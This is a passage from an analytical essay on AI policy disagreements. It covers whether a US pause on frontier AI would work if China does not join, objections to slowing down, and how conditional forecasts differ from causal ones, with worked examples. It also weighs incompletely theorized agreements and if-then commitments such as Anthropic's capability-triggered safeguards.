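Someone who puts *q* at 70% should want the halt, and someone who puts it at 50% shouldn't. But Lifland's plan allows the US to restart, so if the halt failed, the US might lose only part of its lead instead of the race. If that lowers the 60% to 35%, the halt is safer whenever *q* is above 20%, and both people would support it.

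Support for a halt therefore also depends on whether people think a country can undo it. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, disagrees with many of the people around her on this question. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a stop would last for an extremely long time, and that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares the opposite view to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

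There isn't much evidence about *q*. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises China on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, saying "Development is paramount". That should lower estimates of *q* a little, but Gao was responding to American companies, and the US government hadn't offered to stop first.

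How Americans argue for a slowdown may also affect whether China would join one. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the US debate want to contain China. If advocates present a slowdown as a way to keep America ahead, China has little reason to join.

### The case against slowing down

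Many opponents of any slowdown think that *q* is close to zero. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called it a "profound mistake". TheWrap reports that the foundation argued the ban would give China, which would keep going, a decisive lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". If that is right, *r* is zero and the ban fails however high *p* is. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has likewise said that a moratorium would cost the US its edge over China. He also thinks that AI companies can regulate themselves, a separate belief that Karpf, for example, rejects.

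In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues that courts would probably strike down many restrictions on AI because the US Constitution protects free speech. In about a dozen conversations with people worried about existential risk, he found only one person who knew about this problem, and that person had read his work on it. His objection is about whether the restrictions would work, so someone who puts the risk at 50% has especially strong reason to check it.

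Rinehart's other objection is that people who want to get ahead of AI's dangers forget the losses from waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that caution can be worthwhile even for a society that is indifferent to risk, because it keeps options open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that waiting also gives up the returns from acting. If advanced AI would reduce deaths, Rinehart writes, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks". Like Bostrom's arithmetic about people now alive, this view could still hold after a large increase in *p*, though Rinehart doesn't say how large.

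Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours the reversible choice, but the two sides disagree about which choice that is. Grace would say that a country can end a pause but nobody can reverse an extinction. Rinehart could answer that deaths from curable diseases during the pause are irreversible too. This disagreement is partly about values, because it depends on whether humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of people now alive.

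### Why a forecast given a policy isn't a forecast of its effect

Disputes about *r* and *q* seem to call for forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Such forecasts can mislead badly, as Alexander (2026) shows with an election example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose that in 2025 we want to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy, so we ask how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. The probability may be higher than if they lose, even if electing them does no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president could help them win and then continue.

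Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. In this example, there is a 50% chance that the economy is already heading for trouble. If it is, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad in 2027 whoever wins. If it isn't, those chances are 30% and 20%. The election therefore has no effect on the economy.

If the Democrats win, there is a 73% chance that trouble was already coming, and the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 56%. If the Republicans win, the chance of a bad economy is 31%. A perfect forecaster would therefore report a 25-point gap even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

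The remedy is to make a forecast for each state of the economy and then weight the states by how likely they were before the election, instead of how likely they look once we know who won. If *Z* is the state of the economy beforehand, the chance of a bad outcome if somebody simply installed the Democrats is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{do}(\text{Dem})) = \sum_{z} P(\text{bad} \mid \text{Dem}, z)\,P(z) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 45\%,$$

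and it is also 45% for the Republicans. The same confusion affected the 2023 collaboration's forecasts for a world with new AI laws.

This works only if the forecasters think of every important thing that affects both the policy and the outcome, and leave out anything that the policy changes. If a law would drive AI companies abroad, for example, forecasts that hold the companies' location fixed will miss its main drawback.

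Ten yes-or-no background variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Alexander notes that an AI forecaster could work through them for a little more money, and that at least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Causal forecasts are difficult to check because history can't be rerun with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's answer is to use *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Politics is harder to predict than a game, but the researchers hope to learn how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones.

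AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year before Alexander's essay, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones, and the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. They are also weak at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and Alpöge's proof came in November. Estimating what a 90-day wait would do to the risk in 2028 requires both answering a conditional question and predicting AI.

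### Agreeing on a policy and leaving the reasons open

People can sometimes support the same policy without settling these disagreements. Legal scholars call it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on what to do and leave open why. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements to AI researchers who are divided between present harms and long-term dangers. They think this approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks intractable. One of their historical examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries accepted despite very different ideas about where rights come from. In AI, they point to the campaign for global rules on military uses, which already brings the two groups together.

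*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares two groups of researchers. The first tends to think that out-of-control AI is very unlikely or impossible for now, and to put the worst-off first. The second thinks such AI will eventually be possible, and tends to count everybody's interests equally, including those of future generations. Both groups want regulation and support many of the same proposals, but stating the reasons for a proposal can undermine that agreement. An open letter of March 2023, signed by more than 30,000 people, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Researchers who worked on present harms, and who might have welcomed some restraint on the industry, criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks.

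In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", which warned that AI might become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (Newsday, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who helped organise it, had previously told Fortune (2026) that many of Daron Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. Acemoglu, whose growth forecast was the lowest of those Cunningham compared, signed too, explaining that he wanted to redirect AI so that it works for workers and society. But he had also become more worried about near-term disruption, so his beliefs and Brynjolfsson's may have moved closer.

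It is less clear what the economists agreed to do. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) describes how society should respond as "less settled". Stix and Maas had warned that a sloppy agreement may converge on a principle so vague that it supports no particular action, while making it harder for people to discuss their differences openly. The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and Normal Technology authors did better, because most of its shared policies were specific enough for a legislator to draft into a bill.

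Stix and Maas name two other dangers. Because nobody has examined the reasons behind the agreement, nobody knows when it will break down, and a change in AI could end it suddenly. If both sides settle early on one policy, they may also never have the conversation that would have led them both to prefer another. Stix and Maas admit that calling the problem urgent takes a side, since some people think AI policy can wait.

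### Tying action to a later finding

People can also agree now on what to do if something specific happens later. Anthropic made such an if-then commitment in 2023, when it promised to adopt stronger safeguards once its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability. In May 2025 it applied the first set of stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

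A sceptic can accept a commitment like this even if he would reject the same measure today. Take a policy with a break-even credence of 1%, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12%. Suppose that the policy takes effect only if a test raises an alarm, and that the test catches 80% of real dangers in time and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe cases. If the alarm sounds, his credence should become

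$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0012}{0.8 \times 0.0012 + 0.02 \times 0.9988} \approx 4.6\%.$$

That is above 1%, so he should sign now. Someone who starts at 20% would go to 91%, and she should sign too if she can't get the policy immediately.

If the test gives false alarms in 20% of safe cases, the sceptic's credence rises only to about 0.5%, and he should refuse. A vague trigger gives him a similar reason to refuse, because he will expect people who already wanted the policy to say that the trigger has been met. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but the company itself judges whether that condition holds. Lifland's plan to resume if China "seems determined" to race has a similar weakness.

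The trigger also has to be a finding that would change the sceptic's mind. In the 2023 collaboration, the evaluators' finding that would have alarmed Yael would barely have changed Blake's view, so she would support a law triggered by that finding and he would not.

The main objection from people concerned about AI risk is that the evidence may arrive too late. If the test catches only a tenth of real dangers in time, a commitment tied to it gives the person at 20% about a tenth of what she would gain from acting now. Amodei observes that legislation moves very slowly, often for good reasons, while AI models took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Agreeing on the law in advance shortens the legislative delay, but only if a warning comes. Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for another warning shot, and Irving expects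 the basic disputes to continue until it is too late to act. Someone who shares Irving's 50% credence but expects dangerous systems to fail visibly in small ways first could reasonably prefer the commitment to the pause he supports.
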